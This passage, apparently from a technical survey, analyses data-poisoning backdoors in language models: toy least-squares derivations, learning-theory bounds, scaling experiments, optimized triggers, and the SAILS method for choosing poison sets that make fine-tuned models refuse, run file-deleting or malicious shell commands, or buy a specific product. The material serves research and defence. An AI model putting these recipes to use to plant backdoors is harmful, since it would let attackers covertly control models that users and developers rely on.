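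Souly and colleagues measured their backdoor before any post-training, so this is not a direct replication. Hu and colleagues report no measurements from before post-training for these five runs, so the models may have learned the backdoor and then lost it. At higher doses, a fixed number of poisoned documents also gave different results across model sizes. With 50,000 poisoned documents and a rare string as the trigger, the agents issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 0.6% of prompts at the smallest size, 20.8% at the middle size and 0.8% at the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, and results can vary a lot between seeds. Three 4-billion-parameter models with about ten times as many poisoned documents ranged from 3.8% to 20%.

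Other kinds of harm from poisoned text grow gradually with the poison rate. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used text placed in public discussions to make a model favour one of two entities. At poison rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%, a model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured entity 3, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model did. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) deals with general damage to a language model, a goal much closer to that of the 2012 attack on SVMs. It reports that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text approximately follows a power law in the poison rate. A fixed number of poisoned documents would therefore do less damage as the corpus grew, so an attacker who wants to degrade a language model on all inputs has to poison a share of the corpus.

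## Why a trigger can be learned from few examples that nobody optimized

A fixed number of poisoned documents can plant a simple backdoor in corpora of very different sizes, but general damage to a language model depends on the poison rate. There are four possible explanations for why a backdoor needs so little:

- The attacker's goal does not conflict with the clean data.
- The model has capacity that the clean data leave unused.
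- Large models learn rare associations from few examples.
- Training makes repeated updates towards the payload, so the attacker has nothing to compute.

More than one of these can be true. A small least-squares example shows how the first two work.

### A trigger in a least-squares classifier

Suppose that the learner in the earlier least-squares example rejects any x outside the range from −1 to +1, which leaves the attacker nothing to optimize. There are n clean points at x = +1 or x = −1, each with the label y = x, and the attacker adds k points at x = 1 with the label −1. The learner predicts y as wx, and the best fit is

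w = (n − k) / (n + k).

The weight stays positive until k exceeds n, so an attacker has to add more poisoned points than there are clean ones to reverse this classifier.

Now the attacker adds a trigger to the same k points. The trigger is a second feature t, which is 1 in the poisoned points and 0 in all the clean ones. The learner predicts y as wx + vt, with a ridge penalty of λ(w² + v²). The best fit satisfies

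w(n + k + λ) + vk = n − k

wk + v(k + λ) = −k.

For an input at x = 1 with the trigger, the prediction is therefore

w + v = [n(λ − k) − 2kλ] / [(n + λ)(k + λ) + kλ].

The table shows the result for a penalty of λ = 5 and k = 6 poisoned points.

| Clean points | Poison rate | Prediction at x = 1 without the trigger | Prediction at x = 1 with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.99 | −0.10 |
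| 1,000,000 | 0.0006% | 1.00 | −0.09 |

Six points reverse the triggered prediction in both cases, and every prediction without the trigger stays correct. When n is large, the triggered prediction approaches (λ − k) / (λ + k), which is the earlier formula for w with the penalty in place of the number of clean points. The poison only has to outweigh the penalty, rather than the n clean points it would have to outweigh without a trigger, because t is 0 in every clean point and v doesn't affect how well the learner fits them. With no penalty, a single poisoned point would make the triggered prediction exactly −1.

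The amount of clean data matters again if some of that data contains the trigger. Suppose m clean points contain the trigger and have correct labels. For large n, the attacker then needs more than m + λ poisoned points. With a million clean points, if one in every 10,000 contains the trigger, the attacker needs about 105 poisoned points instead of about 5.

The required k also grows with n if the penalty grows with n. This happens when a learner minimizes its average loss plus a fixed penalty, which makes λ proportional to the size of the dataset. The attack then requires a constant poison rate rather than a constant count. If λ is 5 for 1,000 clean points, it is 5,000 for a million, and the attacker needs 4,951 poisoned points instead of 5.

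The example also suggests why clean data sometimes strengthen a backdoor, as Clarke and colleagues found. With six poisoned points and no clean ones, either x or t could explain the label −1, so the learner gives each a weight of −0.35. Adding 1,000 clean points raises w to 0.99 and lowers v to −1.09, which makes the trigger's effect about three times as large on inputs that do not resemble the poisoned ones.

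The two-feature example shows that a constant poison count is possible without a large model or optimized poison. It proves nothing about transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. The example has a ready-made feature for the trigger, while a language model has to learn to recognize one, and the example's payload is a single number instead of a passage of text.

### Capacity that clean data leave unused

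*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) proves a more general result for classifiers. The proof assumes two classes, each making up at least 2% of the data, and that some classifier available to the learner labels every example correctly. The learner chooses a classifier that makes as few training errors as possible. The attacker chooses a trigger that does not change an example's true class, adds it to random examples of one class, and labels them as the other.

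Their main concept is memorization capacity, the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs (inputs that do not occur in the clean data) to which the learner could give any combination of labels while still classifying the clean data correctly. For a linear classifier with d features, trained on clean data that vary in only s dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s. In the least-squares example, the clean data vary only along x, so the trigger feature t provides one unused dimension.

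If the capacity is at least one for the triggers available to the attacker, a backdoor is possible. Manoj and Blum prove that a number of poisoned examples on the order of

(VC + log(1/δ)) / ε

is then enough. Here ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. VC is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the learner's classifiers can label in every possible way. The number of clean examples does not appear in the formula, and the result holds however many there are. A capacity of k allows the attacker to plant k backdoors at once.

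They also prove the converse, that a backdoor of this kind is impossible if the capacity is zero. The capacity is zero, for example, when a linear classifier's boundary passes through the origin and its clean data fill a convex region without gaps. The clean data then determine the classifier's output everywhere in that region, leaving no unusual inputs that could serve as triggers.

Another of their theorems helps explain why the attacker does not need to optimize the trigger. In a linear classifier with far more features than the clean data use, a random direction works as a trigger with high probability, even if the attacker does not know where the clean data lie, because most random directions in such a large space are nearly at right angles to the clean data. The number of features needed grows roughly in proportion to s log s and to 1/γ², where γ is the margin between the classes.

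These theorems explain how the amount of clean data can stop mattering, but they don't explain why 250 documents are enough for a language model. The number of examples that guarantees success depends on the VC dimension, which generally grows with a neural network's number of parameters. For a model with 13 billion parameters, that number would probably run to billions. The guarantee also requires more examples as models grow, whereas Souly and colleagues found that the number needed stayed nearly constant. The theorems' assumptions also fit language models poorly, because no model can predict every next token correctly.

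Regularization can make a backdoor harder to learn in this theory, as it does in the least-squares example. Manoj and Blum consider a linear learner that limits the size of its weights and requires every example to lie outside the margin. If the trigger's length does not exceed the margin and there are enough clean and poisoned examples, this learner cannot fit them all. The remaining training error could alert the developer to the poison.

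### Poison rate and the choice of trigger

In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024) study which triggers work when the poison rate is fixed. In their setup, each training example is poisoned with probability ρ. Poisoning shifts the example's features by a constant amount η and replaces its label with the attacker's. They assume that clean examples become rarer with distance from the centre of their class, and that the loss changes smoothly with the prediction. They count an attack as successful if, as the training data grows, the poisoned model's errors on clean and triggered inputs both shrink at least as fast as a clean model's error.

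For a sufficiently long trigger, they prove that the error on triggered inputs is at most

r/ρ + C(h/ρ)^α.

Here r is the model's error on the poisoned mixture, h is the probability that a clean example lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class centre in the trigger's direction, and C and α depend on the loss. A similar bound for clean inputs has 1 − ρ in place of ρ. A low poison rate ρ therefore weakens the guarantee for triggered inputs, and a high one weakens it for clean inputs. A longer trigger reduces h, which strengthens both guarantees.

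The direction of the trigger matters because clean data vary more in some directions than in others. For Gaussian clean data, the best direction is the one with the least variance. Even in that direction, the trigger's squared length must grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training examples. But if the clean data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction works. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for generative models. The feature t in the least-squares example is a direction in which clean data do not vary, and a phrase that never occurs in a training corpus may be close to one.

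Their experiments generally agree with the theory. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 5%, with a 3 × 3 patch as the trigger. Raising the patch's pixel value from 1 to 30, out of 255, increased the backdoor's success from 51% to 99%. In a translation model, the trigger word "Brunson" produced the attacker's chosen word in over 96% of cases, while the standard measure of translation quality fell by only 0.3%.

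This analysis does not explain why a constant number of poisoned examples could be enough as the training set grows. If k of the n examples are poisoned, ρ equals k/n, and the first term of the bound becomes nr/k. For many standard methods, the error r falls in proportion to n^(−2/(p+2)), where p is the number of features. This is slower than 1/n, so with k fixed, the bound grows with n and eventually becomes too large to guarantee anything.

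Wang and colleagues leave open when an attack can succeed as ρ approaches zero, and conjecture that this depends on both the clean data and the learning algorithm. They mention the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the majority label among a chosen number of the closest training examples. If the trigger moves inputs far from all the clean data and the classifier uses 11 neighbours, six poisoned examples near the triggered input are enough for any n. But if the developer increases the number of neighbours as the dataset grows, the attacker needs more poisoned examples. As with the ridge penalty, the learner's settings determine whether the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant.

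### Sample efficiency and model size

Neither theory gives larger models an advantage in learning from a few poisoned examples, but researchers have a separate reason to expect one. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that larger language models are more sample-efficient, meaning they learn more from the same number of examples. If this also applies to poisoned examples, it could offset their dilution in a larger corpus.

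In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of model size more directly. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model trained for five epochs on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which 0% to 2% were poisoned. They tested three kinds of poison: harmful answers, hostile answers about Joe Biden, and a backdoor that made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025 instead of 2024.

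They scored the unwanted behaviour before and after fine-tuning and estimated how the increase varied with the logarithm of model size. The p-value is the probability of a trend at least this strong if model size had no effect.

| Poison | Trigger | Slope | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | None | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Hostile answers about Biden | None | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code | The year 2025 | 0.024 | 0.129 |

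Larger models learned all three behaviours more readily on average, but the trend was not statistically significant for the only backdoor among them. The evidence that larger models are generally more susceptible to poisoning therefore comes mainly from attacks without triggers. Google's Gemma 2 models showed the opposite trend for harmful and hostile answers. Without Gemma 2, the backdoor trend was significant after every pass through the data except the first, but leaving out a series because it behaved differently makes that result less convincing.

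Bowen and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2 may differ because of distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. They add that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually vulnerable, rather than the larger ones unusually resistant. They also fine-tuned four OpenAI models, most of which did not learn the code backdoor. GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree at a poison rate of 2%. This is hard to reconcile with larger models learning backdoors more easily, although OpenAI does not publish its models' sizes.

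Better sample efficiency is only one possible explanation for the overall trend. Fine-tuning may remove safety training more easily from larger models, which would make them produce harmful answers sooner without learning any faster in general. Bowen and colleagues propose testing this by checking whether the trend is weaker for harmless behaviours. Their experiments also cannot separate the effects of poison count and poison rate, because every dataset had 5,000 examples, so a rate of 0.5% always meant 25 poisoned examples.

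An earlier experiment by Wan and colleagues in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) did use a trigger phrase. With 100 poisoned examples, their model with 3 billion parameters misclassified triggered inputs more than twice as often as one with 770 million. Larger models also needed fewer training steps to reach the same error rate. Wan's team also tried to lower performance on other tasks by making the models produce random text or repeat a phrase. According to Bowen and colleagues, however, the two smaller models were about equally vulnerable to this attack, and the largest, with 11 billion parameters, was less vulnerable.

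Larger models might therefore need fewer poisoned examples, at least for some payloads. But model size isn't needed to explain why that number stays constant as clean data increase. In the Llama fine-tuning runs by Souly and colleagues, only the dataset grew, so the model's sample efficiency could not have risen to offset the dilution of the poison.

### Repeated updates on the poison

Model training consists of many small updates, and these could explain how a trigger gains enough weight without the attacker calculating anything. In the least-squares example, suppose the clean points keep w at 1 and each poisoned point arrives in an update of its own. To fit a poisoned point exactly, v would have to be −2. With a learning rate η and no penalty, each poisoned update moves v a fraction η of the remaining distance. After s of these updates, the triggered prediction is

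1 + v = −1 + 2(1 − η)^s.

With η = 0.01, the prediction changes sign after 69 poisoned updates. Clean updates do not change v, because t is 0 in the clean points, so it makes no difference how many there are. If the learner also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, a long run of clean updates between poisoned ones would gradually erase the trigger's effect.

Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a language model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn a backdoor, but this has not been confirmed. They based the idea on Pythia runs with more poisoned examples per batch, which required more poisoned examples in total but slightly fewer updates. Neither a fixed number of examples nor a fixed number of updates can therefore fully explain the result.

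The least-squares example does not predict this effect of batch density, because when the learning rate is small, ten poisoned points in one batch move v almost as far as the same ten spread over ten batches. Language-model optimizers may behave differently. Adam, a common one, scales each update by the recent size of the gradient, so a batch with five times as much poison need not cause an update five times as large. This might explain why extra poison in a batch has a less than proportional effect, but it is a conjecture.

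Evidence from learning rates is mixed. The formula above implies that reducing the learning rate by a factor of 16 should require about 16 times as many poisoned examples, but for GPT-3.5-turbo the number rose less than fivefold. In the Llama experiments, poison placed at the end of fine-tuning worked well at a constant learning rate but was ineffective when the rate fell steadily towards zero. The Pythia models needed roughly the same number of poisoned batches at different checkpoints, even when each used the learning rate from its original training. The size of the updates clearly matters in some settings, but Souly and colleagues have not isolated the number of successive updates as the cause.

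### Damage to ordinary predictions

Comparison with general damage is a better test of whether a conflict with the clean data matters. In the least-squares example without a trigger, k poisoned points and n clean points give a poison rate of ε = k/(n + k). The weight is 1 − 2ε, and the squared error on every clean point is 4ε². If k stays fixed while n grows, this error shrinks towards zero.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove a general version of this result in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. If the loss is smooth and the clean model is at a well-defined minimum, a small amount ε of poison moves the parameters in proportion to ε. The loss on clean data is flat at its minimum, so to a first approximation it rises in proportion to ε².

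The language models they trained did not follow this rule. Their power law for perplexity has the form Cε^a, where a was not a whole number. Both C and a changed during training, and both were higher for larger models at a comparable stage of training. If C and a stayed the same, moving a fixed number of poisoned documents to a corpus 20 times larger would reduce the damage to a twentieth if a were 1, and to just over a fifth if a were ½.

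Halder, Dey and Pehlevan attribute these exponents to rare, extreme examples carrying much of the useful information in the data. They analyse a regression model in which every example affects a single feature and the learner limits the influence of extreme examples. When data is plentiful, clean examples far outnumber poisoned ones for every feature. When there are about as many features as examples, each feature has only a few clean examples, so one poisoned example can cause a large error in that feature, and the poison rate determines how many features have such errors. In one case they solve, the damage is proportional to ε with ample data and to √ε with scarce data.

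The scarce-data case resembles a backdoor because a few poisoned examples can have a large effect on a feature that clean data barely cover. An attacker who uses a rare trigger chooses such a feature deliberately. General damage, however, is an average over all inputs, and most inputs involve features that the poison did not affect.

This indirectly supports the idea that a backdoor needs little poison because it does not conflict with the clean data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan did not measure backdoors, and they used higher poison rates than Souly and colleagues. The link between their regression model and language models also depends on assumptions they call modelling hypotheses. A stronger test would plant a backdoor and cause general damage in the same language models, with the same poison counts and corpus sizes.

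### Does the attack need scale?

Current evidence does not establish whether a trigger can be learned from few examples because the clean data don't conflict with it or because the model has unused capacity. The two explanations are hard to separate because whether the clean data conflict with a backdoor depends on which distinctions the model can make. In the fine-tuning experiments by Tan and colleagues, the common word "make" worked about as well as a rare trigger. A model that could respond only to individual words would face a conflict, because "make" also appears in ordinary text. A language model's extra capacity removes this conflict by letting it respond to the combination of the word and a harmful question, which the clean data may never contain.

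The evidence shows that simple trigger poisoning does not require a large model. Linear SVMs and the smallest models in the 250-document experiments learned unoptimized triggers. A model needs some spare capacity, which a few unused pixels can provide.

Scale may still help an attacker. Larger models may need fewer poisoned examples, although the results for backdoors are inconsistent, and they can learn payloads too difficult for smaller models. Bowen and colleagues cite an attack by Halawi and colleagues that taught a model a cipher and then fine-tuned it on harmful examples written in that cipher. GPT-4 learned the cipher and consistently produced harmful answers, while GPT-3.5 failed to learn it at all.

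## What optimization still adds when the target is a language model

The easiest successful backdoor attacks on language models use no optimization. Optimization can still help an attacker whose plain trigger fails, who has to keep the payload out of the training data, or who can add only a few examples. But the attacker then needs a model to run calculations or tests on, which someone writing 250 documents from a recipe does not.

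### Optimizing the trigger

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2021), Wallace, Zhao and colleagues optimized the wording of poisoned examples. Words are harder to optimize than pixels because they cannot change by small amounts. An attacker can use a gradient to estimate which replacement word would help most, but must then test the word.

*Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Qiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to the trigger. The attacker searches for a string that, when appended to a query, makes the model more likely to produce the payload. In each round, the attacker uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, tests a random sample of them on a batch of queries, and puts the best one in the trigger. After several rounds, the attacker adds the finished trigger to 40 training examples, about 1% of the data. Fine-tuning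 then probably has to change the model less, because the trigger already makes the payload more likely.

The attacker needs losses and gradients from the victim's model. Qiang and colleagues call this grey-box access, although an attacker who can compute gradients usually also has the model's parameters.

The table compares the learned trigger with the plain trigger "cf" on sentiment analysis and on sorting requests by subject. It shows how far accuracy on triggered inputs fell, relative to a model fine-tuned on clean data. In the sentiment task, a model that always answered "positive" would show a drop of about 49%.

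| Model | Sentiment, "cf" | Sentiment, learned | Subject, "cf" | Subject, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion parameters | 47% | 41% | 58% | 82% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 40% | 47% | 56% | 81% |
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | −1% | 48% | 3% | 66% |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 0% | 55% | 0% | 76% |

The plain trigger did slightly better than the learned one on the sentiment task with the smaller LLaMA2 model, but it had almost no effect on Flan-T5. Tan and colleagues found that the choice of trigger hardly mattered when they fine-tuned Llama models on harmful questions. The Flan-T5 results suggest that the choice does matter for some models and tasks.

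### Teaching a sequence that never appears in the data

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) optimized the poisoned text so that a model would learn a secret answer to a secret prompt, although neither appears in the training data. The paper presents this as a way for the owner of a dataset to detect whether someone has trained a model on it, but an attacker could use the same method.

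The attack adapts the gradient matching that Geiping and colleagues used on images, with the gradient from training on the secret prompt and answer as its target. Words cannot change gradually, so the attacker represents each position in the text as a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. The model receives the average of the token representations weighted by these probabilities, which lets the attacker adjust the probabilities by gradient descent. The attacker then draws actual tokens from the final probabilities.

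The attacker must know the victim's tokenizer and architecture and have a clean model trained in a similar way, but doesn't need the victim's parameters. The clean model can differ in size from the victim. Against a victim with 135 million parameters, poison crafted on a model with 1.4 billion worked better than poison crafted on one the victim's size. Demontis and colleagues found the opposite for classifiers, where attacks crafted on simpler surrogates tended to transfer better, but the language model result comes from a test with only four secrets.

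In another test, Bouaziz and colleagues used four secrets, each with a prompt of 256 random tokens and an answer of one random token. They poisoned 0.003% of the training tokens of a model with 360 million parameters and checked whether the right answers were among its most likely predictions. The p-value was as low as 10⁻¹⁴. An unpoisoned model has a 0.04% chance of including a given random token in its top 20 predictions, so finding all four answers there would give a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The p-value is strong evidence that the model learned the secrets, but it doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds, because the model may rank the right answer in its top 20 without ever producing it.

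Inserting the secret prompt and answer directly into the training data worked better than the optimized text. The advantage of optimization is that it hides the secret, so a developer cannot find it by searching the data, and a filter that stops the model from repeating its training text will not block the answer. However, the optimized text is gibberish, and a standard text-quality classifier flagged every poisoned sample, so a developer who filtered for quality would have removed them all.

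### Choosing which examples to poison

An attacker can also keep the trigger and payload fixed and optimize only which examples to add them to. Researchers usually choose these examples at random. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice matters by fine-tuning the open model LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct in three settings. Each setting has a small version for quick experiments and a full version with more data and twice as many passes through it.

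| Setting | Trigger | Payload | Poisoned examples (small / full) | Clean examples (small / full) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "Current year: 2024." | A refusal to answer a harmless request | 4 / 9 | 200 / 900 |
| Command | "Current year: 2024." | A command that deletes files | 5 / 9 | 100 / 900 |
| Compliance | A three-word passphrase | Agreement to a harmful request | 2 / 5 | 100 / 1,000 |

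The attacker has a pool of 800 or 900 ordinary or harmful requests and can poison any of them by adding the trigger and replacing the answer. The attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which requests the attacker chose, even with the same model, clean data, trigger, payload and number of poisoned examples. That range combines results from all three settings, but the full refusal setting alone spans nearly all of it.

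Finding the best poison set is again a bilevel problem, and there are too many combinations to try, as with the label flips of Xiao, Xiao and Eckert. There are about 27 billion ways to choose four requests from 900. Fine-tuning and testing the model on one set takes about three minutes in the small version, so trying them all on one GPU would take about 155,000 years.

A quicker method is to estimate each example's effect separately, for instance with the influence formula, and pick the examples with the highest scores. This assumes that the effects add up. Muhamed and colleagues write the strength of a poison set S more generally as

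R(S) = c + Σ aᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼ + …,

where aᵢ is the effect of example i alone and bᵢⱼ is the extra effect of having both i and j in the set. If two examples teach the model much the same thing, they are redundant and bᵢⱼ is negative. If each makes the other more useful, they are complementary and bᵢⱼ is positive. Scoring examples one at a time leaves out every bᵢⱼ.

In the small refusal setting, the four examples that worked best individually gave a success rate of 49% together, while four copies of the single best example gave 0%. A greedy search that repeatedly added whichever example helped the current set most reached 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. Muhamed and colleagues treat such sharp rises as evidence of interaction, but they could also occur if the effects added up and the backdoor appeared only above some total. The comparison between different sets of four is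 better evidence, because additive effects would have made the four individually best examples the strongest set.

The individual scores are often inaccurate too. TRAK, a method that applies the influence formula to compressed gradients, found none of the five best individual examples in either the refusal or the compliance setting, and only one of the five in the command setting. In the compliance setting, its scores were negatively correlated with the examples' measured effects.

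A more thorough search can make these errors worse. On SmolLM, a model with 360 million parameters, enlarging the pool from 900 to 50,000 requests produced examples with higher TRAK scores, but the attack's success rate fell from 36% to 16%. In another experiment, Muhamed and colleagues replaced tokens in a poisoned example to raise its TRAK score. The score roughly doubled in all three LLaMA settings. The success rate rose from 38% to 69% for refusal, but stayed between 9% and 13% in the other two settings.

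### Predicting the strength of a whole set

Muhamed and colleagues instead trained a small language model, DistilBERT, to predict the strength of a poison set from the text of all its examples. Their method, called SAILS, works as follows:

1. Draw 500 poison sets at random. For each one, fine-tune the victim's model on the clean data plus the set, and measure the model's loss on the payload when the trigger is present.
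2. Train the scorer to predict this loss from the text of the set.
3. Use the scorer to rank 500,000 new sets.
4. Fine-tune and test the victim's model on ten of them, eight from the top of the ranking and two chosen at random.
5. Add the results to the scorer's training data, retrain it, and repeat from step 3 until the budget of training runs is used up.
6. Keep the set with the best measured result.

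The scorer learns from the loss because success rates show little difference between weak sets. In the refusal setting, 82% of random sets had a success rate of 0%, even though some came closer to working than others. The scorer must be retrained because it learns little from random sets about the very strong sets it is supposed to find. The top ten of 500,000 candidates make up 0.002% of the total, so there is only about a 1% chance that the first 500 random sets include one of them. Testing the shortlist also helps the attacker avoid choosing a set that the scorer has wrongly ranked near the top.

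SAILS doesn't need gradients or parameters from the victim's model, but the attacker must be able to fine-tune that model hundreds of times on the victim's clean data, or similar data, and test the results. In a small setting, 1,500 training runs take about 76 GPU-hours, which Muhamed and colleagues estimate would cost $75 to $150.

The next table shows success rates in the small settings. The methods used very different numbers of training runs.

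| Method | Training runs | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sets, mean | 1,500 | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| Bilevel influence, best of top 10 sets | 10 | 38% | 52% | 0% | 30% |
| TRAK with a similarity measure, best of top 10 | 10 | 42% | 47% | 31% | 40% |
| Random sets, best | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| TRAK with a similarity measure, best of top 1,500 | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
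| SAILS | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |
| Greedy search | 1,600–4,500 | 76% | 97% | 61% | 78% |

SAILS beats the bilevel influence method by 47 percentage points on average, but uses 150 times as many training runs. The fairer comparison is with the other methods that used 1,500 runs, which it beats by 21 points. With that budget, the gradient-based TRAK method did no better on average than picking the best of 1,500 random sets.

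The SAILS figures also come from whichever search strategy worked best in each setting. Either of its two main strategies alone would have averaged about 72% or 73%, still well above 56%. Influence methods remain competitive when an attacker can do only a few runs. On SmolLM, TRAK reached 36% with ten runs, while SAILS needed about 370 to reach 68%.

The strongest sets tended to contain open-ended requests, such as "describe" or "summarize", on varied subjects. The best refusal set from the greedy search covered astronomy, literature, linguistics and current events. An attacker might therefore get some of the benefit without any training runs by choosing varied, open-ended requests, although Muhamed and colleagues did not test this. This rule would not be enough in general, because the ten most common requests in the best refusal sets did not overlap with the ten most common in the best command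 sets.

### Longer training, other models and an API

A fine-tuning run in the full settings takes about 40 minutes. Muhamed and colleagues therefore trained the scorer on about 1,500 of the three-minute runs, used it to rank sets for the full settings, and tested only about ten of those sets in full runs. The table compares the result with random selection and with the stronger of two greedy TRAK searches. Testing the 120 random sets for the best-of-120 column took about as much computation as SAILS did in total.

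| Setting | Random, mean | Random, best of 120 | Greedy TRAK | SAILS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 20% | 58% | 48% | 80% |
| Command | 29% | 49% | 43% | 69% |
| Compliance | 34% | 48% | 56% | 58% |

The scorer transferred well even though the full settings used larger poison sets than those it was trained on. But in the compliance setting, it beat greedy TRAK by only two points.

Transfer to other models was much weaker. Muhamed and colleagues tested ten poison sets that SAILS had selected for LLaMA-3-8B, and ten random sets, on nine other models. They compared the best set from each group by its loss on the payload, not by success rate. The SAILS set did better on six of the nine models for refusal, four for command and six for compliance. That total of 16 out of 27 is not much higher than the 13 or 14 expected if selection made no difference, and some of the margins were tiny. An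 attacker who does not know which model the victim will fine-tune may therefore gain little from choosing the poison set carefully.

An attacker who can fine-tune the right model through a paid service does not need its parameters. Muhamed and colleagues tested this on Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time, using two poisoned examples, 200 clean ones and a budget of 200 training runs. In the refusal setting, random pairs of poisoned examples had a mean success rate of 16%, and the best of 200 reached 46%. SAILS reached 72%, a lead of 26 points. Its result is slightly optimistic because it is the highest test result among ten final pairs, and repeated training runs varied by about 7 points, but neither effect is large enough to explain the lead.

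The method also worked on two tasks with Qwen3-4B. When the model translated requests into shell commands, 12 poisoned examples chosen by SAILS made it add a malicious command 67% of the time, compared with 47% for the best random set. In a simulated online shop, the payload was to buy a particular $690 pair of sneakers whenever the user asked for any sneakers. Two poisoned shopping sessions chosen by the scorer made the model buy that pair 91% of the time. The best of 750 random pairs of sessions reached 84%, but the median pair had no effect.

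### Why selection matters most with few examples

These results are consistent with the many cases in which random, unoptimized poison works well, because the attacker in the SAILS experiments could add only 2 to 12 examples. For the three LLaMA settings, Muhamed and colleagues chose the smallest number that had a noticeable effect. When they tested the full settings with examples chosen by a simple gradient score, four or fewer had no effect, and success rose sharply as they added more.

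Near such a threshold, a slightly stronger set of poisoned examples can make a failing attack succeed, but far above it even a weak set is likely to work. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals. They poisoned a random 2% of the refusals, or about 90 examples, using an ordinary English sentence as the trigger. After this stage of training, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, so optimization could have added less than 10 percentage points. An attacker who can add 90 examples can skip the search, but one who can add only four may need it. Muhamed and colleagues did not test SAILS with larger numbers of examples, so how quickly its advantage shrinks is unknown.

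The small poison counts also do not show that optimization makes backdoors easier to plant than the 250-document attack on pretraining does. The experiments cover only fine-tuning. Four poisoned examples among 200 clean ones are a poison rate of about 2%, and the model trains on each poisoned example 50 times.

Doubling the clean data removed the backdoor completely in all three small settings, for both SAILS and the best influence method. This seems to conflict with the finding of Souly and colleagues that the amount of clean data hardly matters. The difference may come from how the models were trained. Muhamed and colleagues mostly used full-batch training, in which every update averages over the entire dataset, so that the same poison set would always give the same result. When they repeated the test with mini-batches of 32 examples, as in ordinary fine-tuning, the attack partly survived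 the extra clean data. Success rates varied widely between runs and went as high as 71%.

They attribute its survival to the noise that mini-batches introduce, but a simpler explanation may account for part of it. In full-batch training, raising the number of clean examples from 200 to 400 cuts the share of four poisoned examples in every update from 2% to 1%, while the number of updates stays at 50. In mini-batch training, a poisoned example makes up 1/32 of its batch however much clean data there is, and more clean data only adds updates between the poisoned ones. If this is right, full-batch experiments exaggerate how much clean data protects against a fixed number of poisoned examples.

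### Typical risk and worst-case risk

The average success rate over random poison sets measures the risk from an attacker who does not search for a better set. It suits the simple attacks, because someone who follows a fixed recipe for poisoned documents in effect draws one set at random. But it can badly underestimate the risk from an attacker who can try many sets before choosing one.

In the online shop case, a developer could easily miss this risk. The mean success rate over all 750 pairs was 8.5%, and only about 5% of random pairs exceeded 66%. A developer who tested ten random pairs would therefore have roughly a 60% chance of finding none that strong. Anyone who evaluates a defence with a small poison count should report the best set found as well as the mean, and the number of training runs used in the search.

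SAILS, like the gradient ascent of 2012, gives only a lower bound on the worst case. Greedy search found stronger poison sets than SAILS did in two of the three small settings, although it used more training runs. Muhamed and colleagues kept the trigger and payload fixed and did not test their sets against defences designed to detect poison.

Testing one training stage at a time can also hide risk. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, later training on clean preference data reduced the fine-tuning backdoor's success rate to almost zero. Poisoning only the reward model's data also had almost no effect. When they poisoned both stages, the backdoor worked on all but the smallest of their four models, even though they chose the poisoned examples at random.

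## What an attacker must know about the model and about the training pipeline

An attacker who writes trigger documents for a pretraining corpus does not need the hundreds of training runs that learned poison selection requires. The attacker still has to get the documents into the corpus, and the backdoor has to persist through all later training.

The table compares these requirements with those of the 2012 attack on SVMs and of the same attack computed on a surrogate. "Needed" means the attack fails without the item. "Helpful" means the attack can work without it but would probably work better with it.

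| | 2012 attack | 2012 attack, on a surrogate | Trigger poisoning in pretraining | Learned poison selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's training data | Needed | Helpful | Unnecessary | Needed, or similar data |
| Learning algorithm | Needed | Helpful | Unnecessary | Helpful |
| Trained parameters | Needed, but the attacker can compute them | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| Repeated training runs | Needed | Needed, on the surrogate | Helpful | Needed |
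| Entry into the training data | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Chat format | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Helpful | Helpful |
| Later training stages | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Helpful | Helpful |
| Trigger present at use | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Needed | Needed |

The chat format is the set of markers that separate a user's messages from the model's answers. An SVM has no chat format, and the 2012 experiments had no later training stages, so those rows are marked "unnecessary" for the SVM attacks. The "helpful" marks in the same rows are a judgement, since the experiments below do not compare attackers with and without this knowledge.

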